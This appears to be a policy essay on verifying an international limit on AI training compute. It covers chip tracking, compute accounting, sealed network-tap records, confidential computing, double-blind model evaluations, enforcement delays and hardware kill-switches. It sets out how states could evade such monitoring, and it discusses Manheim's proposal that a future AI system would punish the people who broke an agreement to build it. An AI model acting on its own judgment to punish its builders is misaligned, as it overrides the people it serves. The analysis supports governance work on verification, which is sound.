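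In a whistleblower programme, employees report violations deliberately. Their government may be watching their phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest regular visits to a building that the verifier has secured. The company would have to send the relevant employees, and everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could pick out those who had talked. There, employees could read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether the declarations were true. Money might encourage them to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, reported awarding whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

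Interviewers would instead look for what employees revealed by accident, such as conflicting descriptions of the same project. They could ask only questions agreed in advance, to avoid learning trade secrets.

The visits and interviews require the inspected state's consent, but national intelligence services can work without it. An international body would struggle to build such a service, because its members would be authorising a new organisation to spy on them. Smaller countries in the agreement would have to rely on the major powers' intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other's violations.

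How well whistleblowing works depends largely on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in time, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.94.

With only 20 people it would be 0.18. This lower figure may be closer for a secret state project, because a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would be much smaller than GPT-4's, and a government could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. Such projects could also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

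An international body may be better placed than a rival government to receive reports from engineers. An engineer who talks to a rival government risks prosecution as a spy, but a treaty could make it legal to report to the international body. That body would not need the power to punish the state, but it would have to protect the engineer's identity.

### Knowing who uses the chips

Finding a chip does not reveal who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from another country. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced rules requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Exporters also need a licence to supply any data centre that provides heavy computing power to companies based in China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded that his government could facilitate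 American checks on companies there to address concerns about how they use advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US Undersecretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. He said that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question", because the US government also wanted to know who could use it from abroad. Singaporean agencies were already investigating chip exports, including whether a local cloud company, Megaspeed, had illegally diverted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars to China.

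Wong's offer is a current example of a host state assisting an outside inspector. It suggests that countries with large data centres might open company records to a monitor if their chip supply depended on it. But the United States is an interested party that can refuse export licences, so Singapore's reasons for cooperating would not apply to an observer without that power. The offer also covers companies but not secret work by Singapore's own government.

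### The compute account

To check how a state used its chips, a monitor can draw up a compute account. The monitor estimates how much computation the chips could have done in a given period, then subtracts the declared work it has confirmed. The remainder is unexplained. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If confirmed work accounts for 95% of this, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the MIRI draft's limit. As the number of chips grows, the same percentage leaves more computation unexplained.

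| Chips | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a 5% gap | Gap large enough to hide 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² | 96% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.96% |

With 100,000 chips, a 5% gap could hide five times the limit, so the monitor would have to account for more than 99% of the computation to rule out a violation. The monitor also has to add each month's gap to the previous ones, because with 10,000 chips, 5% a month is enough for a full run in two months. The stricter limit for models that existed before the agreement is even harder to police, because the same 5% monthly gap would be enough for five runs of 10²³ FLOP.

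Even a 5% gap may be hard to achieve, because an electricity meter doesn't directly measure a chip's rate of computation. Utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the programming. Baker and colleagues suggest three methods. The monitor can count the hours that chips were active and assume that the operator did the declared work efficiently. It can measure the electricity the chips used and estimate how many operations they perform per unit of energy. Or it can check whether their power use rises and falls as the declared work should make it.

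Counting hours can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose 10,000 chips spend 30 days on a declared run at 40% utilisation, and the monitor believes that good engineers could have reached 45%. At that rate the work would have taken 26.7 days, which leaves 3.3 days unexplained. The chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, more than the limit. The operator may have hidden a run or just written slow code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could help honest operators reach the expected efficiency, though this might mean giving technical help to a rival.

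Electricity measurements have a similar problem. If the monitor's estimate of operations per unit of energy is 10% too low, the owner of 10,000 chips can hide about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error, but could require millions of sensors, and the owner would have to let inspectors install and read them on site. An outsider without access could at best estimate the power use of a whole data centre, including cooling, which is much too rough for this purpose.

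An account of chip use is also useless if the declared work is fictitious. The monitor could check for this by rerunning samples of the work on a trusted cluster or comparing the declaration with data from network taps.

A monitor that only needs to rule out large training runs may not need such a precise account. Scher and Thiergart would first exclude facilities that cannot support runs of that size, then concentrate on the rest. One of their more promising proposals is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry text to users, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, though they would need physical access.

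On the assumptions used here, 128 chips working alone would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the monitor would have months to notice, but they would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about 23 days. The method therefore suits data centres that mostly run finished models, provided the monitor has some other way to detect further training of those models.

### Scattered training and better algorithms

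Developers can train one model across several data centres (decentralised or distributed training). Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They expect a state that breaks the agreement to spread its work more widely than an honest developer would. A monitor therefore cannot ignore medium-sized sites, and satellite searches become less useful.

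The MIRI draft exempts only very small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or two years on the draft's own assumptions. Many such clusters working together could get there much faster, so the draft forbids owners to link them. Enforcement would depend mostly on chip sales records and on people who knew about a violation. Baker and colleagues think both could remain effective, since a widely scattered training run is likely to involve many accomplices.

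Better algorithms are a deeper problem because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then train it in about three days instead of 29, and a 5% gap at a site with 10,000 chips would hide almost five such runs a month. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

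Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would make chips harder to account for, and ordinary computers would eventually need inspection. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and would rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check their work. A monitor could probably keep in touch with that many people, but a small group working on an algorithm might leave very little evidence.

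## Checking computations without exposing secrets

Verifying a limit on training runs requires checking what the chips compute as well as counting them, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security much harder to avoid. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could dispel that fear by giving inspectors unrestricted access.

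In Coe and Vaynman's model, access must give a high enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. In the earlier example, deterrence needed a detection rate of 67% and the rivals' own monitoring reached 30%. Suppose that every extra ten percentage points exposes secrets worth 3 to the rival, and that the inspected state will accept a total exposure of 10. Closing the 37-point gap would mean an exposure of 3.7 × 3 = 11.1, so no agreement is possible. A technique that cut the exposure to 1 per ten points would reduce the total to 3.7, and the two sides could sign.

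Iraq shows what can happen when no level of access both reassures other states and keeps the inspected state secure. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, since those limits would have required inspections that Britain resisted. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off between verification and security can be a serious obstacle, but not how often it is decisive. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

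In the model, two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. This differs from the earlier finding that even certain detection fails if a cheater keeps most of the gain, because Coe and Vaynman compare cheating with having no agreement at all. A cheater who is caught at once only restarts the race that both sides wanted to avoid. This requires the other side to be as ready to race as it would have been without the agreement, and a government that had dismantled its chips would not be. But on this argument, fast and discreet checks would let an observer sustain some agreements that otherwise need a guarantor.

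The trade-off gets worse when a data centre holds other secrets, as it might if it served paying customers, an intelligence agency and a military programme at once. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment. They also suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify even if an army then moved them to undisclosed locations.

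Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes a design requirement called "filterability". The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore the rest. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a hostile state.

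Even a very narrow answer reveals something. A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers could not reveal a model that takes up trillions of bits. But the dates and subjects of the checks could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley warns that the AI tools that help a monitor find a forbidden run can also combine such traces with power use, satellite images and hiring to estimate a country's plans. A government can also store the data and analyse it again later with better tools. Separating the signal can therefore protect a model's contents much better than it protects a programme's pace.

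### A green light for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. A country without nuclear weapons cannot examine a warhead closely, because doing so would help it build one, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a solution called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer compares it with the radiation expected from the declared material. The device then shows a green or red light and deletes the measurements. Each country built a prototype from a joint design, using ordinary commercial parts that either side could check for alterations.

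The two governments tested the procedure in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Both prototypes worked. Inspectors had to give up their phones and watches and write on numbered notepads, which the hosts read before releasing them. The hosts also supplied the equipment and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Nobody checked during the exercise whether the hosts had tampered with the equipment. This is a large omission, because inspectors can't rely on a positive result from equipment the hosts could have altered.

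A second exercise, in December 2010, went less well. Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons establishment whose staff had been told to put security first and not to volunteer help. Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The barrier could hide the measurement, but the inspectors also needed to know about the room and the container to trust the result. Without those details, they could not tell whether someone might remove material by another route or whether the hosts could fool the detector. They left with incomplete information and no suitable plan for future inspections.

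The partners tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 the improved device could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but the partners were still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working facility.

These exercises are good evidence that an outsider can help design and use a measuring device without learning the secret it measures. They are weaker evidence that the method would work against a country determined to cheat, because Britain and Norway are allies, the "warhead" was a mock-up, and neither country had anything to gain from deceiving the other.

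### Re-running a sealed record

AI researchers have proposed something similar for data centres. They would use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both rivals have inspected and secured. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for the recording device. Combined with a trusted cluster, it would work like this:

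1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through the device. The device overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages and sends the rest on at fixed intervals. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither controls the result.
2. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find other data that would fit it.
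3. The verifier receives only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the inspected state a copy of everything the verifier gets, so the state can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The inspected state keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the state has to bring the matching data to the trusted cluster. If it has changed a single character, the hashes will not match.
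5. The cluster repeats the declared work with the declared model, code and inputs, and compares the results with the record. Only the word "consistent" or "inconsistent" leaves the room.

Cankaya and colleagues design the recording device and leave the re-run to other researchers. They calculate that if one in every 1,000 records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, regardless of the amount of traffic. A more careful cheat who falsified only one record in 10,000 would reduce that chance to 27%.

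The trusted cluster could be small. For a training run, it could repeat the computation between two of the snapshots that Shavit proposed saving. Repeating 0.1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 10²² FLOP, which 100 chips could do in about 2.9 days at the speed assumed in earlier examples. A hash does not go out of date, so a government worried about exposure might want to delay the checks until its secrets had lost some of their value, though a long delay would also help a cheater.

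AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer when a computation is re-run, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Someone could hide information in those differences, and Cankaya and colleagues regard this as by far the largest remaining leak in their design. They estimate that in the worst case someone could smuggle a whole model out of a very large data centre in a few days. Software that makes AI computations exactly repeatable would mostly solve the problem, and some developers already have such software.

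The design also records only what enters and leaves the data centre. It would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out, but it would not stop the training. A state that wanted to use the model only inside the building might need to send out very little data. Cankaya and colleagues assume that other methods, such as compute accounting or further taps on the cables between chips, will cover this gap. They also assume that guards and inspectors will ensure data has no other way out.

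Nobody has yet built or tested the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. They want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

### Taps, chips and a neutral data centre

A chip could also keep records of its own work. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data. The chip shows them only the result and signs it to confirm which program it ran. Harack and colleagues think either taps or chips could produce the sealed records, which a neutral data centre would check. The rivals would build, maintain and guard this centre together, and neither would see the data inside.

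| | Maturity | Time | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Proven components, but no tested system | Perhaps several months of focused work, or longer at full scale | Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both must trust that no cable bypasses the taps |
| Security features in chips | In commercial use, but doubtful against a major power | Some available now; several years for new ones | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer |
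| Neutral data centre | A proposal | Part of a system that might take a few years | Each side must trust its own inspectors and the joint guard |

The time estimates come from Harack and colleagues, who assume that governments make a serious effort. They admit that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing taps everywhere. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest kinds of tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

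Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip would give the clearest view of what it computes, because every other method relies on inference from outside the chip. But the same chip would have to do the work and report on it, and manufacturers usually put speed ahead of security. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated security features in several leading companies' products. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, so governments might have to replace millions of them.

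Trust in the manufacturer is an even harder problem for the United States and China. China would have to believe reports from Nvidia's chips, and the United States those from Huawei's. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Taps can use simpler chips from older production lines, which the two countries could make together. Taps are therefore more promising for a first agreement between them, even though confidential computing is more developed.

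Using both taps and chips would be better than using either alone. If each missed 30% of violations independently of the other, together they would miss only 9%. But if both sent their records to the same neutral data centre, a flaw there could defeat both. The centre would also be an extremely attractive target for spies, because it would handle both countries' secrets.

The verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. The inspected state would then have to run tests it could not read on its best models. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting each test's output to a pass or fail and restricting what the test can do with the model. That would protect the model's contents, but the state would still have to accept that the test was fair.

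### The OpenMined tests

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argued that existing methods gave too little protection to evaluators' secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined tried to protect both sides, working with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. A researcher wrote a test using mock versions of the model and the questions, and the institute and Anthropic both read and approved the code. An Nvidia H100 chip with confidential computing, in a Microsoft data centre, then received the encrypted model and questions, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher.

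The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The pilot protected no real secrets. It used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide. Trask and colleagues relied on Nvidia and Microsoft services to confirm that the chip was in the right state, and they left the security of larger groups of chips to future research. Harack (2026) claims in *AI Verification* that companies could apply the same approach at scale today, which seems optimistic given what the pilot left untested.

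A more demanding test followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Neither could see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and Google could not see their questions or the answers. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not achieved this.

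The test described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied partly on technology from the company whose model they were testing. That may be reasonable when the company wants the test to succeed and its reputation is at stake. The equivalent between hostile states would be American officials sending secret weapons questions to a Chinese government data centre and trusting the answers. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China breaking it.

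The tests also could not show how much computation had gone into a model or whether its owner had trained another one, because they measured only how the finished model answered questions. They are therefore more relevant to a promise to test models before release than to a limit on training runs. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards, which would fall far short of a treaty.

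### Whether the rivals still need an outsider

Harack makes a strong case for replacing human inspectors with code, because a program can discard everything except the result, while people remember what they see. Every party can read the entire program beforehand. If that is enough, the United States and China could check each other without a neutral third party.

Shared code would also make an observer easier to believe when it must keep the details secret and report only a conclusion. If both rivals have inspected the program that produced the conclusion, they don't have to trust whoever announces it. But they still need people to confirm that the computer ran that program on the right data.

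Somebody has to compare the machines with their designs and look for hidden components. The United States and China both have experts who can do this, but most other countries do not. If those countries joined the agreement, they would need an outside body to inspect the machines for them, or would have to trust the two rivals' findings.

The equipment also needs guarding. The two rivals could put their own seals and cameras on it and station guards together, but this arrangement may be fragile. In 2010 and 2011, American and British teams played two nuclear states in another dismantlement exercise. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the teams first negotiated which equipment to use and how. Even so, the exercise showed how easy it was to disrupt confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists'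 *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Rivals should expect more difficulty than these close allies had. An outside guard could at least keep the evidence safe if one side withdrew its staff during a crisis.

The two governments can choose random samples without an outsider if each contributes half of a random number. Requesting particular samples, however, can reveal intelligence. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese run on 3 March, asking for that day's records would reveal the suspicion to China. An outsider could mix such requests with random ones and hide who had made them, though both governments would have to trust it with their suspicions.

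Mismatches are the hardest part to automate. Suppose the trusted cluster checks 3,200 records a month, and that faults and software differences make 0.1% of honest records look wrong. An honest state will produce about 3.2 mismatches a month, and a state that also falsifies 0.1% of its records will produce about 6.4. If six or more mismatches in a month trigger an alarm, and the errors are independent, the alarm will go off in about 62% of months for the cheating state. It will also go off in about one month in ten for the honest state.

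A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cheating, so somebody has to investigate the mismatches. That may mean reading the data the system was meant to hide. Harack and colleagues leave governments to decide whether every check needs human judgement or only those with ambiguous automatic results.

This is probably where an outsider is most useful. An engineer from a third country who examined one failed record would learn much less than an inspector with full access to the data centre, and would worry the inspected state less than an engineer from its rival. The information barrier let Norway help inspect weapons that it could not lawfully examine closely. Sealed records could similarly make many more countries acceptable as observers, because they would rarely see anything secret. If the inspected state refused to open a failed record, the outsider could report the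 refusal, but not whether a faulty chip or a hidden training run had caused the failure.

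## Turning a finding into a consequence

An inspector may find that 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre, or a trusted cluster may flag a sealed record that does not match the declared work. Neither finding has any consequence for the inspected state until somebody acts on it. Getting from an anomaly to a penalty usually takes five steps, and at each step at least one party can block the process.

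| Step | Who can block it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The inspected state, by stalling | An observer can ask and publish the reply; a verifier can set a deadline |
| Managed access | The inspected state, or any government whose consent the treaty requires | A verifier can inspect; an observer needs an invitation |
| Finding | Governments on the verifier's board | A verifier rules on the facts |
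| Decision that the breach is serious | Any state with a veto | A guarantor decides whether its promise applies |
| Consequence | Whoever has to carry it out | A guarantor acts |

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but limits what they see, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the question.

An observer can start this process, but the rivals must then work out what happened themselves. A verifier can take it as far as a finding. A guarantor has to decide whose finding to rely on. If it waits for the verifier's, anyone who can block the verifier can also block the guarantor. If it uses its own intelligence, it can act sooner, but the accused state can more easily call the penalty a hostile act.

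Years can pass between a finding and a consequence, as they did with North Korea. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites there, and North Korea refused. About seven weeks later, the agency's board declared the country in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year the country first tested a nuclear device.

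When one body blocks a step, states can sometimes move the decision to another. In 2016 and 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed Syria's government for several chemical attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons organisation, where no state has a veto, voted to let its staff identify attackers. Investigators could then name those responsible again, but Russia could still veto any punishment by the Security Council.

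The parties to a compute agreement could also remove a step by deciding beforehand which findings count as serious. Three missing chips may be a clerical error, but a treaty could define a gap as serious if the missing chips would be enough to reach the FLOP limit within a month.

### Ambiguous evidence

Many anomalies will have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, it could investigate the suspicious site or team more closely by checking more chips, interviewing more people or repeating more of the declared work. Such an investigation would inconvenience the inspected state, giving it a reason to keep careful records.

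The next response is to let the verifier see more than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually returns only a yes or no could return a few kilobytes of detail, though Baker and colleagues warn that this might be enough to leak an algorithm. People could also examine the evidence directly, starting with the state's employees who know the work. As a last resort, the verifier's staff would read the code.

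In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a week's pause costs about $3.4 million at a site with 10,000 chips, and about $670 million for a country with 2 million. So it makes sense to pause only the suspicious site where possible. A pause stops only the chips the verifier knows about.

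The remaining option is to impose part of a penalty without proof, which Baker and colleagues propose as a defence against a state that breaks a major rule through many small, ambiguous violations. Suppose a state divides a violation worth 10 into five parts, each of which looks suspicious but proves nothing. If the others punish only proven breaches, the state gains 10 without penalty. If they impose half of a penalty of 5 for each part, the penalties total 12.5, which is more than the state gains. But an honest state with one innocent anomaly would lose 2.5 under the same rule, so this option suits repeated incidents better than isolated ones.

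A state can avoid giving the verifier any evidence by refusing access. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could presume that such a state has broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. The second option is especially useful to an observer, who can establish a refusal without judging any technical evidence.

The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be close to the penalty for cheating. If the penalty for a proven violation is five times the penalty for refusal, a cheater will always refuse. An honest state may also refuse, to protect an unrelated military project, so the rule is fair only if managed access lets that state show it is complying without exposing the project.

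### Whether the response comes in time

Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days. Analysts then need 14 days to confirm a finding, the accused state has 30 days to dispute it, and the other parties take 60 days to respond. A government that plans well will start its violation just after an inspection.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The state moves 1,000 chips to a hidden site and starts a forbidden run |
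| 29 | The run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 | Inspectors discover that chips are missing |
| 44 | Analysts confirm the finding |
| 74 | The dispute ends |
| 134 | The consequence takes effect |

At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the hidden cluster finishes its run more than three months before the state faces any consequence. By day 134 it could have completed four such runs and more than half of a fifth. Even a penalty imposed on the day of discovery would come one day after the first run finished.

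To respond in time, the parties would have to shorten every stage. If continuous monitoring revealed the missing chips after one day, analysis took four days, the dispute seven and the response 14, the consequence would take effect on day 26. Of the 108 days saved, 69 would come from governments arguing and acting faster, which no instrument can make them do. Governments can also take much longer than 60 days. European states waited six years after Iran's first breaches of the 2015 deal before triggering the return of UN sanctions, a process that then took 30 days.

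A forbidden run is easier to stop at a declared site than at a hidden one. With the faster monitoring and analysis, a precautionary pause on day five would interrupt the run at about 17% of the limit, and the dispute could continue while the chips were off. At a hidden site, somebody would first have to find the cluster, and ten thousand hidden chips would finish the run in about three days, before any committee could act.

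In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes starting the response before anyone breaks a limit. Governments would agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in computing or in the share of AI research done by AI systems. If the signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

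Governments may find such a brake easier to accept than a penalty, because they can apply it without accusing anyone of cheating. But somebody must still decide when a warning sign has appeared, and much of the evidence would be in the companies' own records. Trump's adviser David Sacks rejected relying on Chinese commitments that month, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that states choose to comply.

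### Who imposes the cost

A late penalty can still deter cheating, but only if it outweighs whatever gain the cheater keeps, as the deterrence condition showed. Its effect also depends on who has to impose it.

| Source of the penalty | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Credibility against a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival resumes what it had stopped | Days, if its chips are intact | High, because the race restarts | High |
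| A coalition withholds chips or markets | Weeks or months to agree, longer to hurt | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Moderate at best |
| Governments list the state after peer review | Months or years | Low for most members | Low |
| A guarantor acts on an advance commitment | Days, if the response is automatic | Falls on the guarantor | Low unless it cannot easily back out |
| A future AI system punishes the cheater | Only once the system exists | None for governments | Unknown |

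A rival's threat to resume its own training runs is the most believable, because it would want to catch up anyway. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this threat for two states. Let *w* be the value of winning the race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *d* be the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *r* the chance that the first state to cheat eventually wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay if

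*w*(1 − *d*)*r* < 1.

With *w* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a state would cheat only if its chance of winning were above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep that chance, *r*, closer to 50%, since the other side would start racing almost at once. But if the value of winning, *w*, is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a small head start might be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Their model also treats losing the race as equal to catastrophe, though they concede that states would probably prefer losing, which would make cheating more tempting.

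Resuming the race punishes both sides. Each may still own many chips that it can switch to forbidden work, and after a breach neither has much reason for caution. A government might therefore overlook a small violation, and a cheater that expects this can keep its violations small.

Other countries could punish a violator without restarting the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that its coalition start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt a dangerous project by other means if necessary. Using force against a nuclear power could start the war the agreement was supposed to help prevent. Export controls are safer, but they don't stop a state from using chips it already owns. The draft acknowledges that a country with existing chips might break out quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild its chips and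 supply chain could need a decade or more.

China has less to lose from a chip embargo than it once did, because the United States already restricts its supply. Its computing power is about one-seventh of America's, according to an estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. China can also retaliate. In September 2026, after American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American AI systems, its commerce ministry threatened to do so if the United States penalised them. The threat is credible because in 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth magnets, and some foreign car makers ran short within weeks. Punishing the United States would be harder still, since many of the countries that would have to do it depend on American technology or protection.

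Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), uses it as a model for AI. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (May 2026), she proposes that expert panels assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. She thinks a deal between the United States and China would need a broader coalition behind it, such as the G20.

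According to AML Intelligence, grey-listing by FATF can drive away foreign capital, and a single objector cannot necessarily block a listing because consensus at FATF does not require unanimity.

FATF listing is far too slow to interrupt a training run. FATF decides on listings at three meetings a year, according to NUP (2026), a publication of Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus. The average wait for a meeting alone would therefore be about two months. Listing has also mostly affected weaker states. After one round of reviews, 22 of Africa's 54 countries were on the grey list, where they stayed about three years on average, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. The harsher black list held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in June 2025, according to *What Is The Cost of Being Greylisted by FATF?*, a guide by the software company Foster Moore. FATF suspended Russia's membership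 in 2023 but did not grant Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Listing could put steady pressure on a government with lax controls on chip sales, but it is unlikely to stop a great power from starting a secret training run.

A guarantor can avoid delay by writing the response into law before any breach. A 1994 American law required sanctions on any additional country that tested a nuclear weapon. India tested in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. The threat of sanctions had not deterred India, and in July Congress exempted credit for farm exports, partly because American wheat growers feared losing sales to Pakistan, which had also tested. So an automatic penalty may take effect quickly but not last. A guarantor would be more believable if it handed over something it could not easily take back, such as money in an account controlled by a third party.

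*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement to punish defection by more than the defector gains, with the future AI system as the punisher. If its training data showed that almost everyone regarded defection as treachery, an AI with broadly human values might refuse to reward the people who had broken an agreement in order to build it, or might punish them. If states adopted the principle themselves and set the penalty at twice the gain, the detection rate needed for deterrence would fall to one in three.

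This would require almost nothing of governments, and a potential cheater could not rule out the threat. However, the cheater might train the system to serve only the people who built it. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and dangerous to its creators too, but a government confident enough to cheat may not agree. The threat also does not apply to a training run that breaks the limit without producing a system powerful enough to punish anyone. Manheim concedes that the agreement would not be enough for safety, but expects it to shift incentives "at least marginally".

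### Chips that block a forbidden run

Hardware could shorten the response from months to seconds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), part of a series commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a security system called flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its main parts. A separate "guarantee processor" would supervise the AI chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In one design, an interlock would put this processor between the chip and the network, so that the processor could check data and block it.

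To enforce a FLOP limit, the processors in a cluster could keep a shared count of the operations in a training run. As the count approached 10²⁴, they would check for a valid approval, such as one showing that the model had passed certain safety checks. If there were none, they would stop carrying data between the chips, which would halt the run without requiring a hearing first.

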